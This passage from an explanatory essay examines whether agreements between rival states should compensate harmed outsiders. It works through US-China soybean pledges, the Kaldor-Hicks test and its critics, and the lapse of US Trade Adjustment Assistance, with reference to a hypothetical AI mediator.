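The two governments tried again after their leaders met in October 2025. State-owned Chinese companies bought about 12 million tonnes of American soybeans, and the White House said China would buy at least 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028. Private Chinese companies preferred Brazilian beans, which were cheaper and faced a 3% duty instead of the 13% on American beans. Baird Maritime's *China to favour Brazilian soybean imports in H1 despite renewed US inflows* puts the extra cost of the American beans at roughly $31 million to $108 million before duties, or $2.60 to $9 a tonne.

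In January 2026, Brazil's grain exporters forecast that their soybean shipments to China would fall from about 90 million tonnes to 77 million, according to Exame's *EUA diz que China vai comprar 25 milhões de toneladas de soja* (2026). That drop of 13 million tonnes equals the increase in American sales to China if they rose from 12 million tonnes to 25 million. Yet the US Department of Agriculture expected Brazil's total soybean exports to reach a record 114 million tonnes. If China buys more from the United States, the Americans have less to sell elsewhere, and Brazil can supply those customers instead. Brazil then loses mostly through lower prices and higher shipping costs. A mediator that counted every diverted tonne as lost income would greatly overstate the harm.

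For much of 2026 the feared diversion didn't appear. *Brazil widens lead over US in China's soybean market despite Trump-Xi deal* (Patrick, 2026) reports that in June China imported 13.7% more soybeans from Brazil than a year earlier and 20.6% less from the United States. But most American soybeans ship after the autumn harvest, so June figures are a poor guide to the whole year. By late October, Chinese buyers had ordered 8.2 million tonnes of the new American crop. *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that China was honouring its soybean commitments, while its purchases of other American farm goods were heading for a seven-year low. China had promised in May to buy at least $17 billion of those other goods a year.

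A tariff cut would have been a simpler way to sell more American soybeans. If China removed the extra 10 points of duty, private companies could choose between American and Brazilian beans by price. Brazil might still lose some customers, but only to cheaper beans, and Chinese state companies wouldn't have to pay extra to meet a target. American growers wanted the cut too. Their association complained that the duty leaves the trade mainly to state-owned firms, according to *China soybean commitments are critical amid continued tariffs* (Ohio's Country Journal, 2026). But a purchase target lets an American president announce a number of tonnes in advance.

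At their summit in September 2026, the two governments used both methods. They backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but left out soybeans. According to the White House, China also agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, Business Today's *US China trade deal* (2026) reports. That could take sales from coal exporters such as Indonesia and Australia. NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields Coal-Buying Pledge As Tariff Talks Extend* notes that China's summary of the meeting didn't explicitly mention coal. If the tariff cuts only remove duties left over from the trade war, other exporters will face the same competition as before the war. But if China cuts its duties on American goods below what it charges everyone else, the cuts will divert trade too.

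### What gave outsiders protection?

| Deal | Outsiders' leverage | Cost of the change to the signatories | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Japan's alliance with one rival, and the other's wish for better relations with Asia | The last 100 Soviet warheads in Asia and an unused American right to match them | Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed |
| Grain settlement, 1987 | Rights under GATT and the threat of tariffs | Import levies, duties and some sales by European farmers | The United States could threaten tariffs again |
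| Nord Stream 2 statement, 2021 | Little beyond political sympathy | $175 million and some loosely worded promises | Up to Germany and the United States |
| US-China purchases, 2020 to 2026 | Cheaper soybeans, in Brazil's case | None, since the signatories changed nothing for outsiders | None for outsiders |

An outsider's leverage seems to have mattered more than how much it stood to lose. Ukraine arguably faced the greatest danger of any outsider in these cases and got some of the weakest terms, while the United States had the power to start a trade war over animal feed. This is a bad sign for a country like C, which has little to offer A and B or threaten them with. Argentina's experience is more encouraging, because it shared in a guarantee that a stronger country had won. A mediator could look for outsiders whose interests overlap and write terms that cover all of them.

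The burden a commitment placed on the signatories did not by itself determine how easy it was to enforce. The Nord Stream promises placed little burden on the signatories and were hard to enforce. The missile change was also a fairly light burden, at least by 1987, but it was much more secure because the Soviet Union would have had to build new missiles to undo it. The grain guarantee required new imports every year, so the Community could back out in any year. Weak enforcement helped the outsider in the soybean case, because China was slow to keep a promise that would have reduced Brazil's sales.

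Officials bargained over these changes directly, without an AI mediator, usually after the outsiders or their allies had protested. The four cases can't show how often redesign succeeds, because they include only disputes where someone noticed the harm and left a good record. They leave out countries that suffered quietly from others' agreements, and any deals that negotiators fixed before a harmful draft became public.

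## Are outsiders protected if they could be compensated but are not?

Some outsiders, such as Ukraine in the Nord Stream 2 settlement, got far less than they thought would make up for the harm. A defender of such a deal might answer that the signatories gained more than the outsiders lost, so they could have compensated the outsiders in full even if they didn't. This is the reasoning behind the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the draft in the worked example passes. Economists devised the test for disputes within one country, and much of the case for it relies on institutions that A, B and C don't share.

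### The problem that Kaldor and Hicks wanted to solve

Until 1846, Britain's Corn Laws restricted grain imports. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landlords. Economists had long supported repeal, but in the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can scientifically compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The Paretian System* describes Roy Harrod's 1938 reply. Harrod argued that if economists can't weigh bread buyers' gains against landlords' losses, the economist as an adviser is "completely stultified", unable to recommend repeal or almost any other policy, since nearly all of them hurt someone.

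Nicholas Kaldor thought economists could avoid the comparison. In a 1939 passage that Feldman quotes, he says it is enough to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffers from the reform. Suppose bread buyers would pay up to 100 for repeal and landlords would accept 60 to put up with it. The buyers could pay the 60 and still be 40 ahead. Each side judges only its own gain or loss, so nobody has to decide whether a landlord's disappointment outweighs a buyer's relief. Kaldor thought it was a political question whether the landlords should actually get the money.

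Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could substitute their own thermometer, meaning a personal view of what is good for society, but Hicks thought this unscientific. They could instead combine the readings by giving each a weight, but he saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Kaldor's method seemed to need neither a personal view nor weights, so Hicks approved of any change that would allow for compensation and still leave a net advantage.

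But he was uneasy about leaving the compensation unpaid. Reforms had usually gone through without it, he wrote, and "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He didn't think losers should always be paid, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a practical way of compensating people, and to subtract the cost of that compensation in lost production. He expected many reforms with small gains to fail once economists did this. The test now named after him is usually less strict, because it leaves out the cost of paying.

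### How the test ranks the packages

The draft passes the test whether or not A and B pay C, because only the total matters when a unit is worth the same to everyone. A package worth (4, 4, 0) would have the same total as the draft, 8, so the test would rank them equally, even though C loses 7 under the draft and would lose nothing under the package.

The test can also compare one package with another. The swap of destroyed weapons and intrusive inspections passes when compared with the draft, but going on to narrow trade fails, because A and B would lose 2 and C would gain only 1. A mediator that followed the test would therefore stop after the swap, leaving C with a loss of 1.

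### Bazerman's rule for negotiators

Bazerman applies the same standard to negotiation ethics by advising negotiators to judge a deal by its net value to society. The Program on Negotiation tells negotiators to consider competitors, customers, their industry and society at large. It also tells them not to give up a deal just because it would harm someone, and it doesn't ask them to compensate those who are harmed.

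This rule does rule out some bad deals. The article's examples of parasitic value creation include bidder collusion, cheating and theft. When bidders collude to keep a price down, the seller loses at least roughly what the bidders gain, so the agreement adds no value. The mineral exporters' agreement, with its total of -2, fails for the same reason. But a deal can create value while also taking some from an outsider, and the draft passes even though it does this.

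Another difficulty is that the people who estimate the net value are usually the ones who will profit. Bazerman, Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues have found that much unethical behaviour in negotiation happens without people noticing, so even honest negotiators are poor judges. The Program on Negotiation recommends asking trusted advisers outside the situation. A neutral mediator could be such an adviser for A and B if they let it show them its estimate of C's loss.

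### A change and its reversal can both pass

In 1941, the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can give contradictory results. Suppose two people share some bread and cheese, and the amounts depend on which of two policies is in force.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 2 bread | 1 cheese |
| Policy Y | 1 bread | 2 cheese |

Both would rather have one of each than two of the same.

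A move from policy X to policy Y gives person 2 an extra cheese and takes a bread from person 1. Under Y, person 2 could give person 1 one cheese. Person 1 would then have one bread and one cheese, which is better than the two breads under X, and person 2 would have one cheese, as before. The gainer can therefore more than compensate the loser, so the move to Y passes.

A move from Y back to X passes too. Person 1 gains a bread and person 2 loses a cheese. If person 1 gave person 2 one bread, person 2 would have one of each, which is better than the two cheeses under Y, and person 1 would be no worse off.

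This happens because a payment's value depends on what people already have. For example, a second cheese is worth little to someone who has no bread. It can't happen in the worked example, which assumes that a unit is always worth the same to everyone. Under that assumption, a change to a package with a higher total passes the test, and the change back fails.

That assumption is likely to fail for real states when one of them is poor. Suppose a naval base near C is worth 6 to A and B. C would want 10 to accept the base, but could afford to pay only 3 to prevent it. Economists distinguish two versions of the test. A change passes Kaldor's version if the gainers could pay the losers enough to accept it. It passes the version usually credited to Hicks if the losers could not pay the gainers enough to give it up.

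| Change | Kaldor's version | Hicks's version |
|---|---|---|
| Build the base | Fails, because C wants 10 and the rivals gain only 6 | Passes, because the rivals want 6 and C can offer only 3 |
| Cancel a base the rivals may already build | Fails, because the rivals want 6 and C can offer only 3 | Passes, because C wants 10 and the rivals can offer only 6 |

Neither change passes Kaldor's version of the test, while both pass Hicks's. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes both versions. That removes the contradiction, but here it leaves the mediator with no change to recommend, so the existing arrangement stays in place. Whether C gets a base next door then depends on whether the rivals already had the right to build one. Even the combined test can give inconsistent results over a series of changes, because a change from Z to Y may pass, and a change from Y to X may pass,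 while a direct change from Z to X does not.

### Losses count for less when the loser is poor

Suppose A and B could put their missiles near either of two countries whose populations are equally large and equally worried. The rich country would pay up to 60 to keep the missiles away, and the poor one could pay only 6. Going by those sums, A and B should put the missiles near the poor country.

Glick and Lozada, economists at the University of Utah, argue that every definition of an efficiency improvement in economics favours wealthy people or firms. They say hardly any textbooks on law and economics even hint at such problems. The bias can be large. Suppose a trade pact brings $500 to someone in A who earns $50,000 a year, and costs $100 to someone in C who earns $1,000. The pact passes because the gain exceeds the loss by $400. But the person in A gains 1% of their income, while the person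 in C loses 10%. If a dollar matters in inverse proportion to income, a common assumption, the loss matters about ten times as much as the gain.

The same bias leads to odd verdicts on theft. If a rich collector steals a painting worth 1,000 to its owner and 5,000 to the collector, the theft passes the test because the collector could have compensated the owner. The same theft by a poor person who loved the painting just as much would fail because the thief could not have paid enough.

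The mediator can reduce the bias by measuring C's loss as the sum C would accept as compensation, though a government desperate for cash may set even that figure too low. The mediator could also give a poor person's dollars more weight, but then it has to judge how much more, which is the comparison between people that Kaldor hoped to avoid.

He probably didn't avoid it. Adding up money also involves weights, because it counts every dollar the same whoever has it. Hicks criticised his predecessors for ignoring that money is worth different amounts to rich and poor, but a test that adds up what people would pay ignores this too. According to the History of Economic Thought Website, the economist Ian Little thought comparisons like this were ordinary judgements about the world. On his view, it is common sense that a dollar means more to a poor person, and there is no need for a method that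 avoids saying so.

### Sen's dilemma

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, has argued that the test is either redundant or unconvincing. If A and B pay C 7, nobody loses from the draft. It is then a Pareto improvement over no deal, so nobody needs a weaker test to defend it. If they don't pay, C is 7 worse off, and it's hard to see why C should feel better just because A and B could have afforded to.

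Kaldor could reply that he meant the test only to show whether a reform makes the country richer, leaving the government to decide whether the losers get any of the money. That is reasonable inside one country, since the same Parliament that repealed the Corn Laws could also have voted money for the landlords. But no parliament has authority over A, B and C, so if the rivals leave the question to politics, they will probably decide it themselves, in their own favour.

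### Losses that nobody owes

Sen's dilemma is most troubling when C has some claim to be spared, but not every loss creates such a claim. Suppose C sells weapons to both A and B and will lose 7 if they make peace, which is worth 15 to them. Few people would say that A and B owe C anything for its lost sales, yet a rule against any uncompensated loss would treat the peace as a wrong to C. The Kaldor-Hicks test handles this case better than that rule does.

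Hicks gave two reasons an economist might not want losers to be compensated. The losers may not deserve much consideration, or they may have taken a risk that they should have allowed for. He thought the second reason was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as new inventions. But he warned that if economists always relied on it, they would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways.

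Both reasons apply to some outsiders more than others. An exporter in C can expect that its customers may someday sign a trade pact with someone else, and can look for other buyers, but a family in C can do little to prepare for missiles across the border. So the mediator needs to consider what kind of loss C faces as well as how large it is. It could treat lost arms sales as a loss nobody has to compensate and lost exports as partly a business risk, but look for a redesign or full compensation where people's safety is at stake. The test does not make these distinctions, because it adds up all losses in the same way.

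### Do losses even out over time?

In a 1941 article, Hicks offered a different defence. If a community makes every change that passes the test, some people will lose from each change, but usually not the same people. After enough time, he thought, almost everyone would probably be better off. In 1972, A. Mitchell Polinsky worked out a more formal version, using the probability that everyone gains from a series of such changes.

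The argument is strong when chance decides who loses. Suppose three states make a long series of deals like the draft. Each time, two of them are the rivals and gain 7.5 each, while the third loses 7. If every state is equally likely to be the outsider, then:

average gain per deal = 2/3 × 7.5 − 1/3 × 7 ≈ 2.7

After ten deals, a given state has about an 8% chance of being worse off than if there had been no deals, and after fifty the chance is below 1%. The states also avoid all the costs of compensation, because nobody has to estimate a loss, argue over a payment or set up an escrow account.

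By the same formula, the argument fails for a state that is the outsider in more than about 52% of the deals, because it loses on average. A small country may be the outsider far more often than that, because larger countries have less reason to negotiate with it. At 60%, it loses 1.2 units per deal on average and can expect to be 60 units behind after fifty deals. If the same two rivals sign every deal, C loses 7 units each time.

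One loss may also make later losses more likely. A country that has become poorer can pay less to avoid the next harm, so its losses count for less in the next calculation. And a state that its neighbours have partitioned can't make up for that loss in later rounds.

A mediator that handles many disputes could improve the odds for C by recording what each country has gained and lost. When two packages have similar totals, it could prefer the one that spares a country that has already lost several times. It would have to estimate losses after all, but wouldn't need to arrange a payment in every case.

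### Could taxes settle the distribution afterwards?

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments should choose legal rules for efficiency and use the income tax to help the poor. Suppose people pay 30% of their income in tax, and a court rule makes higher earners pay more damages for the same accident. If the rule costs people, on average, an extra $1 for every $100 they earn, it discourages work about as much as a 31% tax would. The rule also distorts how carefully people drive, while a 31% tax could redistribute the same money without that effect.

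By the same reasoning, A and B should choose the package with the highest total and leave the gains to be shared out through taxes, but no tax authority covers all three countries. The European Union comes closest. Its common budget moves some money to poorer members but is small compared with national budgets. Rich countries also give aid, but they decide how much to give and to whom.

Even inside one country, the argument for leaving distribution to taxes concerns the gap between rich and poor. An income tax doesn't identify the people a policy has hurt, so it gives the herders who lost their grazing land nothing extra if they are no poorer than other taxpayers. The argument is therefore weak for C, and it doesn't fully address the harm to people inside A or B either.

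### Would outsiders have agreed in advance?

The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner argued that people can consent to a rule before they know whether it will hurt them. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no grounds for complaint. Similarly, drivers might choose an accident rule that leaves some victims uncompensated if the rule makes insurance cheaper for everyone. In his view, a driver who would have chosen that rule before the accident can't reasonably object to it afterwards.

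Applied to states, the argument goes like this. Before any of them knows whether it will be A, B or C, each would accept a rule that allows deals with a positive total, because each expects to gain about 2.7 from a deal like the draft. But it would have better rules to choose from:

| Package | Average gain for a state that doesn't know its role | Worst role |
|---|---|---|
| The draft | 2.7 | -7 |
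| Destroyed weapons, intrusive inspections, wide trade | 4.7 | -1 |
| Destroyed weapons, intrusive inspections, narrow trade | 4.3 | 0 |

No state in that position would choose the draft. A state that cares only about its average gain would pick the package with wide trade, while a cautious one might give up a third of a unit to be sure of losing nothing. Posner's argument therefore supports redesigning the draft. A and B can use it to justify C's loss only when no better package is available.

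Critics such as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin object that consent someone would have given isn't consent. The objection seems particularly strong for states, which generally know whether they are large or small. C has little reason to accept a rule on the grounds that it might have been A.

States sometimes agree on such rules in advance, and their agreements are better evidence of what they would accept. The members of GATT, for example, allowed customs unions and required talks on compensation only when a union broke a tariff promise. So outsiders accepted some losses without compensation, but not all. This protects outsiders less than C would want but more than the Kaldor-Hicks test does.

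### What happened to Americans who lost from trade

If gainers usually compensated losers, it would matter less that the test doesn't require them to. Trade with China is a good way to check whether they do, because economists have measured both the losses and the payments. *The China Syndrome*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, some with many factories making goods that China also exported and others with few. The study used China's trade with eight other countries to separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand.

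The table shows what happened when a decade's growth in Chinese imports was $1,000 per worker greater.

| Yearly change | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wage and salary income, per working-age adult | -$549 |
| All government transfers, per resident | +$58 |
| Disability insurance, per resident | +$8.40 |
| Unemployment benefits, per resident | +$3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, per resident | +$0.23 |

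The income and transfer figures aren't directly comparable because residents include children and retired people. Autor and colleagues also calculated transfers per worker, which rose by about $113, still only around a fifth of the fall in wage income per adult. Some of the individual estimates are imprecise, and the one for Trade Adjustment Assistance could easily be zero.

Congress created that programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, yet disability insurance grew more than 35 times as much. Many of the people who lost out had never worked in a factory. Wages outside manufacturing fell by about 0.76%, as laid-off workers looked for other jobs and local businesses had fewer customers. A programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports will mostly miss these people.

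The study compares areas with one another, so it leaves out effects that the whole country shared, such as cheaper goods, and can't show whether trade with China passed the Kaldor-Hicks test. It does show that the places that lost most got back only a small part of what they lost. In 2019, almost a decade after the surge in imports had levelled off, employment and income per person were still lower in the more exposed areas.

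### A compensation programme that lapsed

Trade Adjustment Assistance began in 1962. It offered job training, help with job searches and relocation, and up to 130 weeks of income support. Workers aged 50 and over could get a wage supplement if they had to take a lower-paid job. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) says the program has served more than 5 million workers since 1974.

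Congress usually renewed and expanded Trade Adjustment Assistance when it passed laws to open up trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* (2025). It did so again in 2015, when it renewed the programme for workers and gave the president new powers to negotiate trade agreements. Those powers and the fuller version of the programme both expired in the summer of 2021, leaving workers with a more limited version for the following year. That version excluded jobs that had moved to countries without an American free trade agreement, such as China, so about 23,000 production workers lost their eligibility, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet*.

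The programme has been closing since 1 July 2022. The U.S. Department of Labor can't accept new petitions, according to a notice still in place in September 2026. Only workers who were certified and had lost their jobs by the end of June 2022 can still get help. Congress provided $790 million in the 2017 fiscal year and $466 million in 2023, but only $29 million in 2024. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $28.8 million. Most of that would keep local offices ready for the remaining workers, who may claim their training at any time.

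A bill to revive the programme went to a House committee in March 2026 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026). All 29 sponsors are Democrats. The Congressional Research Service says Congress faces the question of whether the programme is still relevant now that the government is raising tariffs. But higher tariffs don't compensate someone who lost a job to imports years ago, and they can create new losers, such as exporters who face retaliation.

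This is one country's experience, and the link between trade laws and renewals may not be the only reason the programme lapsed. But it suggests that losers are more likely to be compensated while the gainers need their support. Compensation lapsed even though American workers could vote and their representatives could bargain over each trade law. C has no vote in A or B, so it has little reason to rely on a promise from them to consider payment later.

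### What a mediator can learn from the test

Despite these objections, the test is useful for checking whether payment could work. If a deal fails the test, as the mineral agreement does, no payment can fix it, so the mediator has to change the terms or drop the deal. If it passes, a version with full compensation is possible, as long as money can move between the countries.

Hicks's stricter version is more realistic, because raising the money has a cost. Autor and colleagues cite a typical estimate that each dollar raised in taxes costs the economy another 40 cents. If A and B fund the payment from taxes, the condition becomes:

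rivals' joint gain > 1.4 × C's loss

Under the draft, A and B would have to spend 9.8 to pay C 7, which leaves them 5.2 of their 15 units. If a deal gave them 8 and C lost 7, it would pass the ordinary test with a total of 1, but their 8 units wouldn't cover the 9.8 needed to compensate C. The mediator can add the expense of inspectors or escrow to the right-hand side.

Failing the test doesn't always make a deal wrong. Suppose A and B are poor and agree to share a river so that their farmers have enough water to survive a drought. Rich resorts downstream in C lose more money than the farmers could pay. The deal fails the test, but many people would support it because the farmers need the water more. The mediator can conclude from the failure only that A and B can't fund the compensation themselves, and that it may need to find a donor or ask C to accept a loss.

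When a deal passes the compensation test, the mediator can write the payment into the terms, so that the deal A and B sign leaves C unharmed. They may refuse, but since the calculation shows how much they would keep after paying C, they can't reasonably claim that the payment would have made the deal worthless to them.
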